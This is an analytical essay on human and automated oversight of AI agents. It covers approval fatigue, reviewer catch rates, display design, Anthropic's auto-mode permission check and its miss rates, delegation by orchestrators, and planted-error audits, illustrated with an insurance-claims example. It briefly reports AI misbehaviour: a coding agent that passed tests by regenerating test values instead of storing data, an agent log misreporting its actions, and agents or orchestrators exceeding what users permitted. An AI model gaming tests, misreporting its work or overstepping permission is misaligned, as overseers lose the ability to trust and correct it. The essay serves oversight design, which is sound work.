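The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic gives no figure for how many harmless commands its check would have blocked in these sessions, though Gusto, a customer, sees the check block something in about 10% of its sessions. Habit or tiredness may not explain the whole drop from 17% to 5%. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the dangerous prompt appeared. If testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt more often, the later results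 come from a less careful group.

Even so, a catch rate of 14% is very low for commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. If claims employees caught the insurer's 185 wrong claims at the same rate, they would stop 25 of them.

Anthropic also has some evidence from people's own projects. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

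### What a 97% approval rate means

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were fine.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They may pay more attention to plans than to single commands, but plans also give them more to object to. A user can reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong design. In a separate study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people make about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, so users may have stronger opinions about plans. The experiment with the testers planted no mistakes in plans, so it didn't test whether people would catch more of them there.

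An insurance employee who has to approve every database lookup will probably read few of the requests, but the same employee might well object to a plan that leaves out an inspection of the pipe.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

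### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published six months before the results of that experiment, gave a more favourable account of experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

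Anthropic sees this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also concludes from this data that oversight changes form rather than disappearing. But it reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability. People with approval fatigue have seen so many prompts that they accept them without scrutiny.

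Interruptions can rise without any improvement in supervision, because users who turn off approval prompts can object to an action only by interrupting. Users also interrupt for different reasons. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, they had enough help to carry on alone. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

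Evidence from code reviews is less favourable. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience with such changes, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments on the code itself. Over the same period, approval rates for human-written changes in the same projects fell. The agents' changes hadn't become smaller, and better AI models are an unlikely explanation because the trend followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date. But the analysis doesn't count the errors that reviewers missed, so some reviewers may have learned which changes needed few comments.

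A company can tell sensible supervision from habit only if it knows which turns contained mistakes. Suppose 10 out of 100 turns contain a serious mistake and an experienced user interrupts nine turns. If seven of those nine contain serious mistakes, the user is supervising well, but if only one does, the user would have done about as well by interrupting at random. A company could find out by inspecting a random sample of turns afterwards and comparing new users with experienced ones. It should also record whether each interruption came before the damage, and count interruptions per hour of the agent's work, since a longer turn gives the user more time to interrupt.

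Approvals need similar data. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking how acceptance rates change as users tire, and whether the agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim over the same period. If people accept more bad actions late in the day, the high approval rate is partly due to fatigue.

Both readings could be true of the same people. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, hypothesizes that those who watch an agent and interrupt it read its approval requests less closely. If so, their attention has moved from the prompts to the running work, and they could approve a dangerous command without reading it closely. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would have no record to test this against.

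### Two reviewers who rely on each other

Adding a second reviewer looks like an easy remedy. If $n$ reviewers each catch a share $c$ of errors, and each is as likely to catch an error whether or not the others do, together they catch

$$1-(1-c)^n$$

Two people who each catch half the errors catch 75% between them. In the claims example, one person catches about 93 of the 185 wrong claims, and two catch about 139.

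Now suppose each reviewer relaxes because the other is there, and each catches only 20%. Together they catch $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$, or about 67 wrong claims. The insurer pays for two reviewers and stops 26 fewer wrong claims than it did with one. To match one careful reviewer, each of the two must catch at least 29%. With four reviewers, each needs to catch only 16%. People in a large group can therefore relax considerably before the group does worse than one careful reviewer, but the insurer is then paying four salaries for the same result.

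Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 two-person crews in the same flight simulator. On average, a student or crew missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number. Skitka and colleagues (2000) published the same conclusion in *Automation bias and errors*.

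That is far from what the formula predicts. Someone who misses 1.85 events out of six misses about 31%, so two such people watching independently would both miss the same event about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. Either the members of each crew relaxed, or they tended to overlook the same events. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The second person also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, as a stand-in for a co-pilot's other duties, and a claims employee usually has other duties too.

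Neither telling the students that they must verify the aid's instructions nor displaying the word "Verify" on the screen significantly reduced their errors. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but not the number of events they missed.

In Anthropic's experiment, the testers and the automatic check tended to miss the same commands, even though the testers didn't know about the check. At least one of them stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, six more than the check stopped alone. If their misses had been independent, that number would have been about 953. Testers stopped 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the software were also harder for people to recognise. A person who saw only the doubtful commands might add more catches, because they would have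 far fewer prompts to answer.

### A wrong link that later stages inherit

Successive checks can also fail because an early approval changes what later reviewers see. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a pipeline in which agents prepare a code change for review, analyse it, help choose the human reviewers, assist them, and store a summary for later use. People approve the results at several points.

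In the first stage, an agent links the change to an issue, the ticket that describes the bug or request behind it. Kamalı and colleagues imagine the agent linking a small user interface change to an unrelated issue. The programmer who wrote the change sees a detailed, authoritative description and accepts it without checking the link. The agents in the next stage then compare the code with the wrong issue and write a misleading summary, which leads the system to suggest reviewers with the wrong expertise.

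Those reviewers may work carefully and still miss the problem because they are comparing the change with the wrong request. The stored summary could also mislead agents on later changes. The same could happen in insurance claims if an agent files a slow leak as storm damage and an employee confirms it. The cover agent would then check the storm clause, and the insurer would send out a roof assessor. The assessor might catch the error by finding the roof undamaged, but an employee who sees only the file can't check the roof.

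The code-review example is a hypothetical from a system proposal, so it is not evidence of how often this happens. It does expose a weakness in the proposal. Kamalı and colleagues rely on people at key decision points, including the programmer, to stop early errors from spreading, but in this example the programmer's approval lets the error through.

### People with AI, and either alone

People and AI systems can work badly together for reasons other than over-trust. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combines the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI agents search for new experiments, select the relevant ones and extract the numbers, and the analysis updates automatically as papers appear. The October 2026 version contains 1,955 effect sizes, each comparing performance under two conditions.

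Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone, with a Hedges' $g$ of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Hedges' $g$ is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it.

However, a person and an AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Across the 171 effect sizes from experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the difference was $g = -0.35$ (from −0.52 to −0.18). Their 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, had found −0.23.

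Over-trust can't explain all of this loss. An employee who accepts every recommendation does exactly as well as the agent. If the agent is better than the person but the combination does worse than the agent, people must be rejecting some good answers or using the AI badly. Over-trust can explain a loss only where the person would have done better alone. In these experiments, the AI outperformed people mainly on tasks that required a decision, so some of the loss on those tasks probably comes from too little trust.

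Combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, for example by taking different subtasks. This was true compared with people alone ($p = 0.005$) and with the better of people or AI alone ($p = 0.031$). For an insurer, this suggests letting the agent extract the figures and the employee judge whether the leak was sudden, instead of having the employee approve everything the agent does. But the experiments differed greatly, and those with divided work may have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory. They also warn that an agent's mistake at an early stage can affect everything after it, and they themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

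### Over-trust under tiered command and in flat designs

None of these experiments compared tiered command with a pipeline or a mesh, so any conclusion about which design encourages more over-trust is an inference from indirect evidence. Skitka's crews show that two people who share responsibility for a check may do no better than one. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. In the meta-analysis, divided work was associated with better results.

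A pipeline with people at several stations seems to encourage them to rely on one another. If four employees each approve one step of 1,000 claims, each makes 1,000 approvals and knows that three colleagues will see the same claims. If the insurer instead gave each employee 250 complete claims, each would make a quarter as many approvals, though each approval would take longer, and nobody could assume that a colleague had checked. Both an orchestrator and a pipeline with all four employees at the last station can assign claims this way, so the risk comes more from overlapping responsibilities than from the pipeline itself.

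Under tiered command, the person at the top can deal with a few plans and results instead of a stream of small requests, which should help if people read plans more closely. But that person receives a finished summary that an orchestrator has apparently already checked, and the invoices are one or more levels down. In Skitka's simulator study, students often followed wrong advice even though gauges on the same screen contradicted it. A manager who has to open another record to find the invoices may check them even less often, which would mean more commission errors.

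The advantage also disappears if the orchestrator forwards every worker's request to the same manager. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer about five actions a day with one that sends about 500. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer is tired and likely to approve a malicious one, so the system with more oversight does worse. This argument is based on a model of reviewer fatigue, with no human subjects, but it agrees with the drop among Anthropic's testers.

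A mesh spreads requests over more people, which should leave each of them less tired, but it also makes it harder to know who has checked what. An employee who receives a claim after three handoffs may reasonably believe that an earlier agent or colleague opened the invoices. The employee can't tell whether anyone did unless each handoff lists who opened which documents.

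## What helps a checkpoint catch errors

An employee can open every document and still miss the freezer, because the agent's trace may have dozens of entries and the employee has a few minutes to find the one that matters. Whether they find it depends largely on how the screen presents the agent's work and how many cases they are sent.

### Long step lists and plausible processes

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants gave errands to Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. They could intervene at any time, and the screen listed every step the agent took, with summaries and screenshots.

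People working with the agent got 16 of 31 attempts wrong. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant believed the log's record that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, though it had added only two. Participants found the step lists long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer.

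In the second study, participants judged finished answers using one of three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, or a "specification" that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 with the linked text and 15 with the specification.

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the kitchen claim would have the same effect, because "read documents, check cover, list losses, pay" looks like a sensible order even when the list of losses includes a freezer that the customer never owned. Each summary came with its own tasks, however, so the tasks may explain some of the difference between 9 and 15. Participants also took longest with the specification, almost nine minutes per answer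 compared with six and a half for the others.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full step list and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary step list. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Step list | New display | Hedges' $g$ (95% confidence interval) |
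|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

For small samples, the formula for Hedges' $g$ includes a correction $J$ as well as the spread $s$ of the individual results:

$$g = J \times \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}}}{s}$$

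The difference in time to recognise a wrong answer is −41 seconds. Dividing this by the spread of about 62 seconds gives an effect size of −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The −0.65 covers only the wrong answers that participants recognised. Over all answers, the time saved was small ($g = -0.29$).

The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with the step list and the same number with the new display. The two extra correct judgements with the new display came from good answers that people had rejected when they used the step list. Participants therefore caught no more errors with the new display, and they felt surer about the ones they missed.

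With only twelve people, these estimates are imprecise. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, and the interval for time includes zero. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero, and each person contributed several judgements, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. A study would need nearly 500 people per display, if each person used only one, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.18. Small studies are better for finding out how people go wrong, such as by trusting a reasonable process, than for measuring how much a display helps.

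The display's green ticks may explain some of the extra confidence, since a tick appeared even when the agent's trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met. In the kitchen claim, if the agent that made up the freezer also supplied the tick beside "every item has an invoice", that tick would be worse than no tick.

### A chat record or a workflow

A display can raise the catch rate when it makes the error itself visible. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 regular users of AI agents review finished work in a total of 46 sessions. In half the sessions, participants saw a chat record with a list of completed steps and the final output. In the other half, they could also open a graph of the workflow and inspect each step's inputs and outputs.

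Participants correctly judged the work in 7 of 23 sessions with the chat record (30%) and 15 of 23 with the graph (65%). The gain varied with the error:

| Error | Chat record | With workflow graph |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The request sent two groups of articles to the wrong destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The request left out a separate list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
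| The agent read the old customer reviews but didn't use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The graph showed the missing book list as a missing branch, but it didn't reveal the fictional place because the steps were in order and the mistake was in the content. A graph of the kitchen claim could likewise show that nobody checked the invoices, but not that somebody checked them badly.

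How people used the evidence mattered too. Those who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the original request, were right in 17 of 23 sessions, compared with 1 of 10 for those who looked only at the output. One participant who missed an error saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the results, and assumed the work was fine. Wu and colleagues didn't assign people to compare sources, though, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

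Every run in this study contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The study therefore can't show whether the graph also makes people reject good work. It compared the graph with a less detailed record than the full step list in the Microsoft studies, which left more room for improvement.

### Making a check cheaper

People may skip a check because it takes too much effort. If so, making the check easier should reduce over-trust. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in five studies with 731 participants, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Earlier experiments had found that people accept as many wrong answers when the AI explains itself as when it doesn't. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that reading those explanations took about as much work as doing the task.

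Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, and it went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The researchers measured over-trust as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

The highlighted route made no clear difference to over-trust in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone. People were more likely to accept wrong suggestions when they got written directions such as "left, up, right" than when they saw the highlighted route, because they had to trace each written move themselves. When the route changed colour after crossing a wall, over-trust fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them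 50 cents instead of one cent.

In the earlier insurance example, a 10-dollar check paid for itself only if more than 10% of claims were wrong. If a better screen cut the cost to 2 dollars, the check would pay for itself once more than 2% were wrong. The screen could show the matching invoice line beside each amount, with a blank next to the freezer because it has no matching line.

Errors were unusually easy to catch in the mazes, because every wrong suggestion left a visible mark and following the route showed whether it was right. The slow leak leaves no such mark if the agent never mentions it. The green ticks in the Microsoft display seem only to make an amount easier to accept, whereas a matching invoice would help the reviewer check it.

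### How developers divide their attention

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used programming agents at work, 12 of them at one company (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). The developers set limits before the work started, planned it with the agent and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

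Reviewing the result was hard because the developers hadn't written the code, and each correction meant reviewing it again. Many took shortcuts. They treated a good plan as evidence of good work, accepted code that passed its tests, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. Some also trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature in it after reading every line and finding that "they looked legit".

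Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary because there is more output than anyone can read. Their interviews don't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through.

### Reviewing the plan, each step or the result

The shortcuts fail in different ways. A person who reads the plan for the kitchen claim can see that nobody will inspect the pipe and can add the inspection before work begins. But the loss agent invents the freezer later, so even a careful review of the plan won't catch it.

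Approving each step could catch the freezer error before the insurer pays. But it also produces a long run of routine prompts, and after such a run, the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped very few dangerous commands. An insurer can require approval only for steps that it can't easily undo, such as sending money or changing a customer's bank details.

Reviewing only the final result comes late and can miss how the agent produced it. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to speed up a data store. The new version was six times faster and passed every test, but it regenerated the predictable values used in the tests instead of storing the data. Passing the tests was weak evidence that the program worked, because nobody had written down that a data store must keep what users put in it.

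Adding reviewers doesn't fix that kind of omission. Krentsel and colleagues point out that reviewers who work from the same requirements and context can share blind spots. If three claims employees compare the payment with the loss agent's list, all three can approve the freezer. One employee who compares the list with the customer's own letter and invoices has a better chance of catching the error. In the workflow study, this kind of comparison was also associated with correct judgements.

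Krentsel and colleagues argue that people should keep authority over important decisions without having to review every step. That authority must include the power to stop the work. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, contrasts a review that only records a rejection with a gate that prevents the next action. If an employee clicks "reject" and the insurer's payment still goes out, the review has recorded the error without preventing it.

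### An automatic check that calls a person

The main alternative to routine approval is software that checks each action and involves a person only when it can't resolve a problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such check for its programming agent.

Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead immediately, as do edits within the user's own project. A fast filter checks everything else and answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, a slower check reasons about the same evidence before deciding. If the slower check also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and asks the user.

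Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that a persuasive one can't lead to a bad decision. The participants who accepted wrong answers because the process sounded reasonable did see explanations.

Anthropic measured false alarms and misses on different sets of actions:

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
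|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes most false alarms but also releases some actions that the filter had rightly stopped. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions and 10 dangerous ones. The filter alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss, on average, fewer than one of the dangerous ones. With both stages, the system would block 40 harmless actions and miss one or two dangerous ones. About one block in six would be justified, compared with one in 90 for the filter alone. A person who has to deal with the blocks is more likely to take them seriously when more of them are justified.

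Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a miss does. Sparing people 810 interruptions may be worth one more deleted test file, but not one more deleted customer database. The 17% is also uncertain. It comes from nine misses in 52 cases, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but overestimated what the user had permitted. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, focused on cases where the limits of the permission were deliberately unclear, and found a much higher miss rate. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which appears to summarise the same test, reports that the check missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%).

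The 17% and the 81% can both be right, because one set of cases came from incidents at Anthropic and the other was designed to be hard. An insurer that adopts such a check needs to know the check's miss rate on the insurer's own actions, especially where employees give vague instructions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

For insurance claims, the software could let agents read files and add notes freely, but check every payment, refusal and change of bank details. An employee would see a claim only after the agent had failed to find an acceptable way to proceed. Because the employee would never see an error that the software missed, the insurer would also need a rule that always sends certain actions to a person.

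### When the orchestrator's instruction looks like the user's

Delegation creates a problem for a check based on the user's permission. Suppose a claims manager asks the orchestrator to "sort out the overdue claims". The manager wants a list of what is holding them up, but the orchestrator decides to clear the backlog and instructs the payment worker to pay twelve claims today.

A check on the payment worker compares an instruction to pay twelve claims with the twelve payments that followed, and they match. The worker receives the orchestrator's instruction where it would normally receive the user's request, so the payments look fully authorised. Only someone who can see the manager's original words can tell that the manager never approved the payments.

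Anthropic therefore runs its check when the orchestrator hands out the work, while the assignment can still be identified as the agent's own choice. The check can block the assignment. It runs again when the worker finishes and covers everything the worker did, because a worker can go wrong after a sound assignment. If the second check finds a problem, it adds a warning to the results instead of discarding them.

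People who take assignments from an agent have the same problem. A roof assessor who receives "approve the full amount" can't tell whether the manager decided that or the orchestrator inferred it. Employees could check if each assignment included the original request and named the person who authorised any payment. Pipelines and meshes need this too, because a claim may pass through several handoffs before anyone spends money. In the experiments with faults planted at the hub, every worker accepted the error, which suggests that workers won't question an instruction unprompted.

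### Planting errors to measure the reviewers

An insurer can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by adding claims with known errors to the queue, recording which ones the reviewers stop, and removing any they miss before payment. The errors reviewers report aren't enough to work this out, because the insurer doesn't know how many others they missed. Software tests airport security staff in a similar way by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

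Ordinary samples contain too few errors to measure a checkpoint's detection rate precisely. In an example from Jarmak, a sample of 100 items contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured rate by 50 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points if there were 40 defects.

Planted errors also give an estimate of the real ones. If reviewers stop $k$ of $m$ planted errors and $r$ real errors, the estimated number of real errors in the queue is

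$$\hat{N} = \frac{r}{k/m}$$

Suppose reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted errors and also catch 70 real ones. They caught 70% of the planted errors, so the queue probably contained about 100 real errors, of which about 30 got through. This estimate rests on only 40 planted errors, so the true total could be between about 85 and 130.

This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. An invented policy number is too easy to find. In the research on automated localisation, a program that learned to spot planted failures did much worse on natural ones. The insurer would do better to reuse mistakes from old claims, such as the freezer without an invoice or the leak that a customer mentioned only in a letter. It should also include sound claims and count how many the reviewers reject.

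People may also look harder when they expect errors. The scalex.dev blog post *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a game in which players approved or rejected an agent's commands. Across 40,000 plays, they missed a third of the threats. The testers in Anthropic's experiment, who didn't know what the study was measuring, missed more than four-fifths. The commands and the people differed, so expectation may explain only part of the gap. An insurer that tests its reviewers by planting an error in every tenth claim may make them more careful than usual. Planting errors rarely, over several months, gives a more realistic measure of how many they miss.

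Employees should know that the insurer plants errors, but not where. If most employees miss the same error, the insurer should first examine the screen and the time allowed. It can then use the same planted claims to test a new display or an automatic check before it goes live.

### What Article 14 requires

European law sets requirements for some of these checkpoints. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people responsible must be able to:

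- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation matters because Skitka's two-person crews missed about as many events as people working alone. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

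The Act classifies systems that assess risks and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. It doesn't list systems that settle household claims, so one that only pays for flooded kitchens probably falls outside Article 14. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as health insurance pricing, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An insurer should check which date applies to its system.

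Article 14 doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require a person to approve each decision. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect tension between the legal duty and the shortcuts developers already take. Awareness of automation bias may not resolve that tension, since training on the bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error in Skitka's simulator. For an insurer that wants to show its oversight is effective, the share of planted errors its employees stop would be stronger evidence than a record of the training they attended.
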